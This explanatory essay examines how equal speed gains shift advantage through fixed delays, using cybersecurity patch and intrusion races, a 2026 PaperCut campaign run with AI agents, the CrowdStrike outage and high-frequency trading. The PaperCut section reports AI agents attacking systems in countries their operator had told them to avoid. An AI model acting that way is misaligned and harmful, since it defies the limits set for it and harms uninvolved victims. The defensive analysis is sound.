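# How equal gains in capability can still shift advantage by shortening decision time

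## Why equal gains should cancel, and how time can stop them cancelling

A symmetric gain raises the capability or speed of two rivals by the same factor. It should leave their relative positions unchanged, and often it does. Suppose that intruders need 20 hours to get from the first visible sign of a break-in to the theft of a company's files, and that the company's security software needs 10 hours to trace and block them. If both become ten times faster, the intruders need 2 hours and the software needs 1, so the company still stops the theft with half the time left. Now suppose that a manager must also approve the block, because it will shut down the sales system, and that the manager takes 4 hours to decide. Before the speed-up, the company needs 14 hours in total and stops the theft in time. After it, the manager still takes 4 hours, so the company needs 5 hours but has only 2, and it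 loses the files.

The intruders' tools improved no more than the company's. The outcome changed because one step in the company's response stayed as slow as before. Similar problems arise in financial markets, nuclear crises and the military use of artificial intelligence, although the cause is not always a slow decision.

### The case for cancellation

Economists model rivalry with contest success functions, formulas that convert contestants' efforts into their probabilities of winning. In the simplest, the ratio contest, a party of strength a facing a rival of strength b wins with probability a/(a + b). With strengths of 100 and 50, the stronger party wins two times out of three. If both double their strength, the probability is still two thirds, or 200/(200 + 100). The same holds for any common factor k, because ka/(ka + kb) equals a/(a + b). In *Contest Functions*, a review of the theory,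 Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya suggest that economists favour the ratio form largely because this property makes it easy to analyse. The formula's popularity is therefore hardly evidence that real conflicts follow it.

The result also holds in some more complicated cases. Squaring each strength before taking the ratio makes the contest more decisive, but the stronger party in the example wins 80 per cent of the time both before and after the doubling. The two sides' efforts may also differ in effectiveness. If each unit of defending strength is worth three units of attacking strength, an attacker with 100 units against 50 wins with probability 100/(100 + 150), or 40 per cent, and doubling both forces does not change that. A contest can therefore heavily favour one side without that side's advantage growing when both sides double their strength.

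Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that success may depend on the difference between two strengths instead of their ratio. On one of the curves Hirshleifer plotted, a party with 100 units against 50 wins about 73 per cent of the time, and a party with 200 against 100 wins about 88 per cent, so doubling both sides' strength helps whichever was already ahead. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit battles on uniform ground, with full information and weapons that keep their effectiveness, and the difference form to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who tire. Few real conflicts come close to the conditions for the ratio form, so cancellation is better treated as a baseline than as a prediction.

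A constant term in the formula also breaks the cancellation. Some contests can end in a draw, which Jia and colleagues describe as a win for "Nature", a third contestant whose effort never changes. Suppose the attacker has 100 units, the defender 50 and Nature 50, and a draw leaves the defender in possession. The defender then keeps what it has half of the time. If both rivals double their strength, the attacker's odds against the defender alone are still two to one. But Nature still has only 50 units, so draws become rarer and the defender's chance falls to about 43 per cent.

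The same baseline appears in work on AI development. Training a model to a given level of performance becomes cheaper over time, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) considers what happens if every developer benefits equally. More developers reach any given level, but those who spend the most on computing also reach higher levels and keep their lead. The paper lists exceptions. If performance beyond some level stops being useful, followers can catch up. In direct competition, such as trading, a small lead in performance may bring a disproportionate reward.

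### Adding time

Equal gains in speed also cancel. If one firm needs 6 hours to finish a task and its rival needs 9, a tenfold speed-up for both cuts those times to 36 and 54 minutes, and the same firm finishes first. Its lead shrinks from 3 hours to 18 minutes, but this matters only if something else in the situation still happens at its original speed.

A race between an event and a response works in the same way. The response window runs from the first sign of the event to the last moment when a response would still help. The response time is how long a party needs to detect the event, assess it, decide and act. A response succeeds if the response time is shorter than the window. Dividing both by ten doesn't change which is shorter, so a shorter window does no harm if the response time shrinks by the same factor.

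Better technology can also lengthen the window. The window opens at the first sign, so a sensor that detects that sign earlier gives the responder more time. The introduction to the journal roundtable *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the example of space surveillance, which can relieve some of the pressure on leaders to decide quickly. The roundtable's contributors are still pessimistic about the short to medium term, partly because many of the other technologies they examine shorten the timeline of a crisis.

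Equal gains in speed can therefore shift advantage only if something besides speed is unequal, and there are four main candidates. The first is a fixed delay, a part of the response time that better technology does not shorten, which takes up a larger share of the window as everything around it speeds up. The second is a single prize that goes entirely to whoever arrives first, so that a lead of a microsecond can win as much as a lead of an hour. The third is fear of being second, which gives each side a reason to act before it is sure and so weakens crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. The fourth is feedback between automated systems, which react to each other's actions and can cause irreparable harm before anyone understands what has happened.

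### Roles and parties

A change that "favours one side" may favour a role, such as the attacker or the first mover, or a particular party, such as a state or a firm. Suppose two states have identical forces and procedures, and either could attack the other. If faster missiles make attack easier, each state becomes more dangerous and more exposed, by the same amount. The change favours whichever state attacks, but it gives neither state an advantage over the other, and both may be less safe than before.

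When the parties to a contest are alike in strength, delays and available moves, a symmetric gain can favour a role, such as attacker, but not a party. In practice parties differ, and one can gain because it usually occupies the favoured role. For example, Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that criminals may hold schools and hospitals to ransom, and that smaller organisations cannot afford large teams of defenders. Hospitals do not break into the criminals' computers in return, so any shift towards the attacker favours the criminals. A party can also gain because its own delays are shorter. If two trading firms use the same software but only one needs a committee to approve its orders, the other benefits more when the market speeds up.

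Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, similarly distinguish a dyadic balance, which holds between two specific actors such as England and France, from a systemic balance, which describes how easy attack and defence are for a typical pair.

### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the classic version of the idea in 1978. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) summarises the argument that conditions that make offensive operations cheaper and more effective tend to make competition between states fiercer.

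Jervis's balance covered both how much attackers and defenders get for their investments and how much a party gains by moving first. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, kept only the first part and defined the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe also treat first-mover advantage, the benefit of acting before the rival compared with acting after, as a separate matter. The separation is useful when the subject is time, because two well-fortified states may each find conquest ruinously expensive and still have a great deal to lose if the other strikes first.

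Strategists often state the balance as a single number. An old rule of thumb holds that an attacker on land needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe noticed that such numbers can hide an assumption that equal gains cancel. If 3 million dollars of attacking forces just offset 1 million dollars of defending forces, and the balance is "3:1", then 6 million must just offset 2 million. They argue that this assumption often fails, and that the balance can change merely because both sides invest more. A wall along half a border does little good, since the attacker goes around it, while a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as useful. Doubling both sides' budgets could therefore favour the defender.

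Their main example from computing concerns zero days, which are software flaws that the makers and users of a program do not know about. Suppose a system contains N flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. With attacker's effort A and defender's effort D, neither larger than N, the expected number of usable flaws is A × (N − D)/N. For a system with 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these values:

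| Effort on each side | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attacker and defender both search a little, they tend to find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. When both search a lot, the defender has found nearly everything, which leaves the attacker little to use. Doubling both sides' effort can therefore help the attacker, as from 2 to 4, or the defender, as from 5 to 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools for finding flaws as an increase in both sides' effort, so their model implies that such tools help attackers at first and defenders later. They add that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour defenders throughout by leaving fewer flaws that only the attacker knows.

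Some contests never turn in the defender's favour. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a simple model of missile defence in which a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. If half of the interceptors succeed and every surviving missile hits, 10 missiles produce 5 hits on average and 20 produce 10. The ship would need to fill the air around it with interceptors to escape this pattern, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

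These models show that equal growth can shift the balance, but they cannot show what faster action does, because nothing in them takes time. All the investments apply in a single round, and a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, as though finding a flaw and repairing it on every affected machine were one step. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that the basic pattern would usually hold with more rounds, but they had not explored this in depth. A whole field also may not have a single balance to shift. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concluded that the domain is too varied for a single answer about the effect of AI.

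### People in the response

People cause much of the delay in a response, and how much they add depends on their role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in while the system acts, although people may have set its rules beforehand.

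The company in the opening example had its manager in the loop, so the 4 hours of deliberation all counted towards the response time. If the company moves the manager onto the loop, the software blocks the intruders after 1 hour, within the 2-hour window. The manager's 4 hours then come after the block, so if the alarm was false, the sales system stays down until the manager recognises the mistake and lifts the block. The better arrangement therefore depends partly on whether a late block or a mistaken one does more damage. Taking the manager out of the loop removes the delay, but also the chance to correct a mistake while it is happening.

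The company could instead tell the manager to decide in 30 minutes. The response would then take an hour and a half, and the block would come in time. But the decision might be worse. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that people make worse decisions under intense time pressure, partly because they fall back on mental shortcuts. So a person can shorten part of what looks like a fixed delay, but their judgement may suffer.

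## When one step of the response cannot be sped up: software attacks and repairs

A short formula gives the largest speed-up that a defender with a fixed delay can withstand. Suppose an attack takes A minutes from its first visible sign to the moment when stopping it no longer helps, and the defender's response takes F + M minutes. M is the work that machines do, such as tracing the intruder, and F is the fixed delay, such as a manager's deliberation. Technology that makes both sides k times faster divides A and M by k but leaves F as it was. The defender is in time only if F + M/k is no greater than A/k, which rearranges to:

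k ≤ (A − M)/F

Suppose the attack takes 60 minutes (A), the machine steps of the response take 20 (M), and the step that cannot be sped up takes 30 (F). Before any speed-up, the response takes 50 minutes, so the defender stops the attack with 10 minutes to spare. When both sides are ten times faster, the attack takes 6 minutes and the response takes 32, with 2 for the machine steps and 30 for the fixed step. The tipping point is a speed-up of (60 − 20)/30, or about 1.33, so the defender loses once both sides are more than a third faster.

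However good the machines become, this response will still take at least 30 minutes, so it can become at most 1.67 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors cannot speed up the steps of a program that must run one after another.

The formula also shows which improvements help the defender most. Halving the machines' work to 10 minutes raises the tipping point from 1.33 to 1.67, while halving the fixed delay to 15 minutes raises it to 2.67. Sensors that detect the attack an hour earlier, making A 120 minutes, raise it to 3.33. None of these changes would let the defender withstand a tenfold speed-up. With A and M at their original values, that would require a fixed delay of 4 minutes or less.

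### The attacker's own fixed delays

Attackers also have steps that faster machines do not shorten. A person may have to choose the victims, find a buyer for stolen access or decide whether to go on. If these steps take G minutes, the whole attack takes G + A/k, and the defender is in time when F + M/k ≤ G + A/k. As k grows, A/k and M/k shrink towards zero, so at high speed the side with the larger fixed delay, F or G, loses. If F and G are equal, they cancel, and the side whose machines need less time wins at any speed.

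A symmetric gain can therefore also rescue a defender. Suppose the attacker's machines need 20 minutes and its operator needs 40, while the defender's machines need 60 minutes and its manager needs 30:

| Speed-up for both sides | Attack (minutes) | Response (minutes) | First to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 90 | Attacker |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | Attacker |
| 4 | 45 | 45 | Tie |
| 10 | 42 | 36 | Defender |

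Whether speed favours attack or defence thus depends on whose fixed delays are longer, which is an empirical question. The arguments Lohn collected about the offence-defence balance in cyber conflict point both ways. Lohn lists the time an attack takes as an advantage for the defender, and the defender's heavier bureaucracy and need for reliability as advantages for the attacker.

### How fast attacks have become

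Organisations defending their computers face two races against attackers. In the patching race, the organisation tries to install a patch, the software maker's repair for a flaw, before attackers exploit that flaw. In the intrusion race, an attacker has already broken in, and the organisation tries to find the intruder and shut them out before they do serious damage. Patching often takes weeks or months, while an intrusion can be over in minutes, so a one-day delay may hardly matter for patching but be disastrous during an intrusion.

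Time to exploit measures attackers' speed. It runs from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first use in an attack, and is negative if the attack came first. Google's threat analysts put the mean at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Mandiant is a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins.

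The mean covers only exploited flaws, which are few. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports more than 10,000 newly disclosed flaws in each of July and August 2026. Google counted an average of 18 exploited flaws a month from January to August that year.

The mean also mixes attacks that come before the patch with attacks that come after it. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, five of them 30 days before the patch and five 20 days after it. The mean is −5 days. If seven of the next year's ten attacks come before the patch, with the same timings, the mean falls to −15 days, although nobody exploited a patched flaw any sooner. Attacks before the patch are common enough to have this effect. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that, of 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, attackers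 first used 97, or 70 per cent, before a patch existed. Faster patching cannot help against such an attack, so the organisation depends on the intrusion race.

Some criminal groups work in pairs, with one group breaking in and handing the access to another, which steals data or encrypts it for ransom. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, writes Kutscher (2026) in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's annual report. Faster computers had little to do with the drop. The criminals removed one of their own fixed delays by reorganising the work. Groups that broke in used to advertise their access on criminal forums, but now they often deliver the second group's malware themselves through an automated process, as SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) explains.

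But a defender may have much longer than 22 seconds, because that figure marks when the second group has its tools in place, and the damage comes later. In one 2025 case that Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the second group's earliest hands-on activity, which ended in destroyed backups and ransomware. Hand-offs also featured in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Mandiant (2026) draws its figures from targeted attacks that its own consultants examined, so they would rarely include attacks that a victim's software blocked at once or break-ins at organisations that could not afford an investigator.

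Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) describes AI as compressing "portions of the attack chain from days to seconds". In the introduction to the full report, Microsoft (2026) gives the change as days to minutes. Both phrases are too imprecise to use in the formula. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, lists the affected steps as finding passwords, moving from one machine to the next and copying data out. These steps follow a break-in, so the claim is relevant to the intrusion race.

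A digest of the same report by Microsoft (2026) gives firmer numbers, including a median time of under 24 hours from the discovery of a flaw to a working attack. One ransomware group went from exploiting a flaw to deploying its ransomware in as little as 24 hours, but its usual pace could be much slower. Between November 2025 and May 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA added more than 110 flaws to its catalogue of those known to be exploited, most of them within a week of disclosure. The catalogue leaves out flaws that attackers ignored, so it cannot show how soon a typical flaw is attacked.

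### How long repairs take

*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports figures that the credit rating agency Moody's published in October 2026. Defenders took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and 107 days to patch other flaws. Organisations evidently prioritise flaws under attack, but this saves them only about three weeks.

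The data came from Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security largely from what it can observe over the internet. They date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed in the previous two years, and Moody's warned that repair times might have changed since. An outside observer may also miss protections other than the patch. If an organisation blocks outsiders from reaching a flawed program instead of patching it, the program may still count as unpatched even though the danger is largely gone.

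The two published figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not show that attackers win by 94 days. The −7 is a mean across flaws and records the first attack on anyone, while the 87 is a median and describes how quickly many organisations make their repairs. An organisation that patches on day 87 loses nothing if no attacker reaches it before then. Its risk depends on how soon it is attacked itself, and that depends on how much work each further victim takes. If every break-in takes a skilled person a day, most organisations with an unpatched flaw will escape attack for a long time. Automation makes the hundredth break-in nearly as quick as the first, so it can shorten the time late patchers have even if the first attack comes no sooner.

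The patching delay can also grow when flaws are found faster. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of flaw-finding left out the time that repairs take. In practice, each discovery adds a patch to somebody's queue. If a company's staff can test and install 100 patches a week and 90 arrive, the queue stays short. If better tools double the discoveries, 180 arrive each week and the backlog grows by 80 a week. After ten weeks the backlog is 800 patches, and a new patch waits eight weeks to be installed.

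Something like this may be happening now. Monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Mascellino. Microsoft expects known but unpatched flaws to increase sharply for several years before they decline. That forecast resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which more searching helps attackers first and defenders later, but here the early losses would come from slow repair.

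### The PaperCut campaign

A campaign in August and September 2026 shows both races in unusual detail. PaperCut makes software with which schools, firms and libraries manage their printing. GreyNoise (2026), a company that runs a network of sensors to attract and study attackers, followed a probably Russian-speaking attacker who used hundreds of AI agents, programs in which an AI model carries out long tasks largely by itself. GreyNoise watched the attacker's own machines, so it could count victims who had not yet noticed anything. The main events were these, in Universal Time:

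| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its security advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker starts work |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real organisation |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass campaign starts, with 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 1 September, 23:12 | The day's total passes 223 systems |
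| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker broke into at least 440 systems, belonging to 395 organisations that GreyNoise could name, in 48 countries. 204 of the systems were in education, which GreyNoise attributes mainly to PaperCut's customer base.

The attacker began four days after the advisory, when a patch was already available, and launched the mass campaign a day later. An organisation that spent two days testing the patch and then installed it would have been safe. The AI agents took just under four hours to get from an empty workspace to the first break-in, but their speed probably made little difference to which organisations patched in time. If PaperCut's customers patched at the pace in Moody's figures, most of them would still have been vulnerable to an attacker who took three weeks. The agents made more difference to the number of victims, because few human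 teams could have broken into 78 organisations in an hour.

In the intrusions, the attacker gained full control of only 12 organisations' networks, about 3 per cent of those it had entered. Gaining control took between 5 and 144 minutes in those cases, so a three-hour response that began at the same moment would have been too late every time.

That low share isn't evidence that the other 383 were well defended, because GreyNoise found that the attacker had not followed up on every break-in. It also found that where days passed between the break-in and full control, the delay was due to the attacker's inaction. The harm extended beyond those 12 networks, since the attacker collected passwords or other credentials from 280 of the 440 systems and may yet use or sell them. Ordinary precautions did work in places, and at least once a filter run by the company Cloudflare in front of the victim's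 server defeated the attack.

The timeline also shows signs of fixed delays on the attacker's side. At 16:04 on the first day the attacker received a request for permission to continue, and the next recorded step came five minutes later. After gaining full control of the first network at 21:00, the attacker left no recorded activity for ten hours, longer than all the development work had taken. GreyNoise does not explain this pause, which gave every organisation on the target list another night to install the patch.

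Automation also reduced the attacker's control. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, but the victims included nine systems in South Africa and five in Brazil, both on the list. GreyNoise was not sure why the agents had not followed the list.

### How much of the change comes from AI

Attackers were exploiting flaws faster than defenders could patch them long before AI agents existed. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020), who studied flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019, described "a constant race" between attackers and defenders. Most of the fall in the mean time to exploit had happened by 2024. Even for 2025, the year of the −7-day and 22-second figures, Kutscher writes that Mandiant did not regard breaches as the direct result of AI. Most successful intrusions still began with human mistakes and badly run systems.

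Given this history, the long decline cannot serve as evidence that equal access to AI has favoured attackers. That evidence has to come from 2026, and so far it is more limited. The history doesn't refute the fixed-delay model, though, because the model works the same way whatever makes the attack faster.

In September, Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovering and exploiting software flaws. According to figures reported by Mascellino, the average number of flaws exploited each month rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Flaws that attackers used before the software's makers knew of them rose only from 8 to 11 a month, although there were 22 in August. By subtraction, exploited flaws that were already public rose from about 2.5 to 7 a month, accounting for most of the increase. Google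 suggested that AI tools may be helping attackers work out from a patch which flaw it repairs.

Slow patching would produce this pattern if AI had sped up the rest of the process for both sides. Defenders would find and repair flaws sooner, and attackers would study the repairs sooner, but installing patches would take as long as ever. However, part of the rise has a simpler explanation, which is that disclosures doubled in the same year and gave attackers more public flaws to choose from. Google also described the confirmed attacks on AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

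One of those cases shows how attackers can start work on an exploit once a defender's discovery is disclosed. An AI agent belonging to the security firm Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more followed within a week. Microsoft says more generally that "a patch is also a disclosure", because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program.

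Attackers may sometimes not need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before the public patch was out. Maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, usually discuss a flaw in private until the repair is ready. The days this takes are also a fixed delay, and they become dangerous if attackers can find the flaw from a rumour.

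Fully automated attacks exist but are still uncommon. Microsoft reports that two AI models completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help, but the network had no defenders, so the test didn't measure whether the attack could outpace a response. The first documented case of automated ransomware extortion came in July 2026. In most complex intrusions that Microsoft observed, people still gave meaningful direction, so the attackers had a fixed delay too. That delay may be shrinking, since Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) describes a shift towards autonomous attacks.

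Another weakness is slow detection, measured by dwell time, the number of days an intruder goes unnoticed. According to SecurityWeek, the median fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The recent rise came largely from spies and from North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities. In each group, half of the intrusions went undetected for at least 122 days. Because these intruders gain from patience, improving the chance of detecting them matters far more than deciding faster after detection.

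A fixed delay in approving the response matters little while detection is slow, but it can decide the outcome once detection improves. According to Help Net Security, organisations that discovered an intrusion themselves took about nine days, or 216 hours. If a manager then needs 4 hours to approve the response, approval accounts for less than 2 per cent of the total time. If machines made detection a hundred times faster, it would take a little over 2 hours, and the manager's 4 hours would make up about 65 per cent of the total.

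### Automated defence

Defenders can also remove a fixed delay from the response. Many companies run security software that watches each machine for signs of attack, such as the rapid encryption of thousands of files, and can cut the machine off from the network. If the software does this without waiting for approval, F drops out of the formula. In the first example above, at ten times the original speed, the response then takes 2 minutes and the attack takes 6. The defender wins at every speed, because the machines' 20 minutes of work and the 60-minute attack shrink by the same factor.

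Microsoft claims that defenders already use AI to cut response times from hours to minutes, and Microsoft (2025) describes a ransomware attack "stopped in under two minutes". Microsoft sells AI security software and chose the example, so the case shows that a response this fast is possible but is weak evidence of how often it happens. Defenders do have good reason to want such speed. SecureWorld's *Decoding the Microsoft Digital Defense Report 2025* highlights Microsoft's finding that, once an attacker is inside, the defender's response time affects the eventual damage more than anything else.

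Automation works best when it responds to minor warning signs. The hand-off figures led Kutscher to recommend that security teams treat routine malware alerts as warnings of a second, more serious intrusion, and clean up before a human attacker starts work. In the model, this lengthens A. It also means acting on weaker evidence, so teams will isolate more machines that were never under attack.

In the patching race, AI helps defenders most when they use it before release. If the maker finds and repairs a flaw before anyone runs the program, users have no patch to install. Once the program is in use, a repair helps only those who install it. An organisation can still shorten its exposure by blocking access to the flawed program while it tests the patch. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to judge themselves by how quickly they reduce such dangers, rather than by how many patches they have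 installed.

Organisations can also let the maker run the software. PaperCut offers a version that it hosts itself and versions that customers run on their own machines, and the campaign hit the customers' machines. A maker that hosts its program can patch it for everyone at once, without waiting for hundreds of schools to act, but a faulty change would also reach everyone at once.

### Why testing is a delay worth keeping

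On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The update was a small file containing new patterns of suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version behind, but it sent these files to everyone at once because they were meant to keep up with attackers. An automatic check missed an error in the file, and computers that loaded it crashed.

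CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had reached about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines, hospitals and banks around the world were in difficulty. The correction could not easily reach machines that crashed each time they started, so in many cases somebody had to restart the computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Some organisations needed days to recover because CrowdStrike had skipped a much shorter delay before releasing the file.

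No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike was hurrying to respond to attackers in general, and its response caused the damage. A trial on a small group of customers' machines would very probably have exposed the error, because machines crashed soon after receiving the file. CrowdStrike later extended staged release to these files.

How long a test should last depends on the danger of waiting. Suppose each hour without an update carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that would cost a company $2 million, so waiting costs an average of $2,000 an hour. Suppose also that an untested update has a 1 in 200 chance of causing an outage that would cost $5 million, an average of $25,000 per update. If testing would catch the fault, it is worth delaying the update by up to 12.5 hours to test it. If attacks become ten times as likely, that limit falls to 1.25 hours.

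Faster attacks therefore justify shorter tests, but rarely justify skipping them. The first hour of testing may catch most of the faults that crash a machine outright, while later hours turn up rarer problems. In the PaperCut campaign, attacks began four days after the advisory, which left time for careful testing. Companies that take 87 days to patch are unlikely to spend most of that time testing, so they could probably cut a good deal of waiting without testing less.

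### Which steps need a person

Software can isolate a laptop, block an internet address or end a suspicious login without waiting for a person's approval. If the alarm was false, one employee loses an hour and a technician undoes the mistake. These steps become pre-authorised actions when a person approves the conditions for them in advance.

Shutting down a hospital's records or a company's sales system, however, requires somebody to weigh the harm of the attack against the harm of the shutdown, because software may not detect that surgeons are operating or that the month's largest order is going through. That person also needs the authority to accept the harm of a shutdown on behalf of patients or customers. This is the clearest case of a human decision that has to come before the response, so all the time it takes counts towards the response time.

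Security teams also ask people whether odd behaviour is innocent. If an administrator's account copies thousands of files at midnight, an intruder may be using a stolen password or an employee may be moving a backup, and a telephone call can settle which. But attackers also use the telephone, to talk victims into granting access. Help Net Security reports that this technique, called voice phishing, was the way in for 11 per cent of the 2025 intrusions whose starting point Mandiant could identify. One group repeatedly posed as employees and asked the help desk to reset their passwords. A human check adds delay but little safety if the person doing it cannot reliably confirm who is calling.

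Other human work can wait until the software has contained the attack. Investigators need to find out how far the intruder got, which a patch does not reveal. Mascellino reports that Mandiant's technology chief, Charles Carmakal, urged customers to check their systems for intruders before patching when attackers were exploiting flaws in Citrix's NetScaler network equipment in September 2026. Carmakal warned that the patch alone might leave the attacker inside. Technicians may have to repair machines by hand, as they did after the CrowdStrike outage. Somebody also has to tell the victims, and GreyNoise and its partners worked around the clock to do so in the PaperCut case. All this work can take days without letting the attacker get further if the containment holds.

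Fewer approvals must come first, and an organisation can reduce their number before any attack begins. If the company in the opening example kept its sales system on a separate network from its office computers, the software could isolate the office computers at once and leave the sales system running. The manager would then need to make a decision only if the intruder reached the sales system.

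## When equally fast parties race for the same prize: automated trading

The fastest trading firms have already automated their responses, so waiting for a manager to decide doesn't slow one firm more than another. Even so, when public news makes a price out of date, the firm that offered to trade at that price usually loses money to rivals that are no faster, in a race that only one firm can win.

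### Standing quotes

Most stock exchanges use a limit order book, a list of the prices at which traders have offered to buy or sell a share. An offer on this list, called a standing quote, stays there until another trader accepts it or its owner cancels it. Firms called market makers keep quotes to buy and quotes to sell on the book throughout the day. Suppose a share is worth £10.00, and a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 and to sell 1,000 at £10.01. If one investor sells 1,000 shares to the market maker and another buys 1,000 from it, the market maker earns £20. The 2p gap between the two quotes is the spread, which investors pay to trade immediately.

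Suppose news raises the share's value to £10.05. Until the market maker cancels its offer to sell at £10.01, anyone can buy the 1,000 shares and gain £40 at its expense. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, which means profiting from public news by reacting before others can update their prices. For example, when futures on the S&P 500 share index jump in Chicago, every trading firm can work out that funds tracking the same index in New York will rise too, so the profit goes to the firm whose order reaches New York first.

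### Equal speed, unequal odds

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, modelled what happens when N equally fast firms see the same news at the same instant. One firm has a quote that the news has made outdated, and it sends a message to cancel it. The other N − 1 firms send orders to trade against that quote. The exchange processes messages one at a time, and because these all arrive together, each is equally likely to be processed first. The quote's owner avoids a loss only if its cancellation is processed first, so it loses with probability (N − 1)/N.

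The owner loses half the time with two firms and 90 per cent of the time with ten. Response time does not appear in the formula, so the owner's odds stay the same if all ten firms become a thousand times faster, but an owner that is slower than its rivals loses every time.

Market makers stay in business because the spread pays them for this risk. Suppose there are ten firms and an outdated quote costs its owner $100 whenever a sniper reaches it first. The owner loses $90 per race on average, and each sniper gains $10 on average because it wins one race in ten. The spread narrows when quoting earns more than sniping, because more firms then quote, and widens when quoting earns less. The two activities earn the same when the market maker collects $100 from spreads between one race and the next, which leaves it $10 after the average loss. With twenty firms, each activity earns $5 per race,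 but investors still pay $100 in spreads. In general, if P is the prize, N the number of firms and I the income from spreads between races, then I − P(N − 1)/N = P/N, so I = P however many firms there are and however fast they all are.

A slower market maker earns the same $100 but loses all of it in the race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) showed that it therefore breaks even, using an extension of the model in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. It can go on quoting, but it gets no share of the prize.

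Firms that want a share have to pay for speed. Suppose two firms win equally often and divide a $100 prize, and either can spend $30 to become faster. If only one spends, it wins every race and keeps $70 instead of $50. If both spend, each wins half the races again and keeps $20. Each firm does better by spending, whether or not the other does, so both end up with the same odds as before and $30 less. Budish and colleagues mention a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds. In their model, new firms keep joining the race until the cost of staying fast uses up each firm's share, so the investors end up paying for such equipment.

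### From milliseconds to nanoseconds

Budish and colleagues also measured how long real opportunities lasted, using prices from 2005 to 2011 for the Chicago futures and a New York fund that tracks the same index. As traders got faster, the median duration fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. The number of opportunities depended mainly on market volatility. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

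A firm that needed 50 milliseconds to react would have had 47 milliseconds to spare in a typical race in 2005. In 2011, at the same speed, it would have arrived 43 milliseconds too late. Equal gains in speed thus shut out any firm that cannot keep up, but they neither create nor remove the disadvantage of holding a standing quote.

The time margins have kept shrinking. A board member of the German exchange Eurex describes in Global Trading's *The need for speed* how some firms now begin sending an order before they have fully processed the data that would justify it. According to Eurex's *Insights into trading system dynamics*, the first bytes of a message reserve its place in the queue. This gave traders a reason to send messages purely to hold a place. In July 2020 Eurex introduced an address to which firms could divert messages they had begun sending but didn't need, so that these would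 not burden the trading system.

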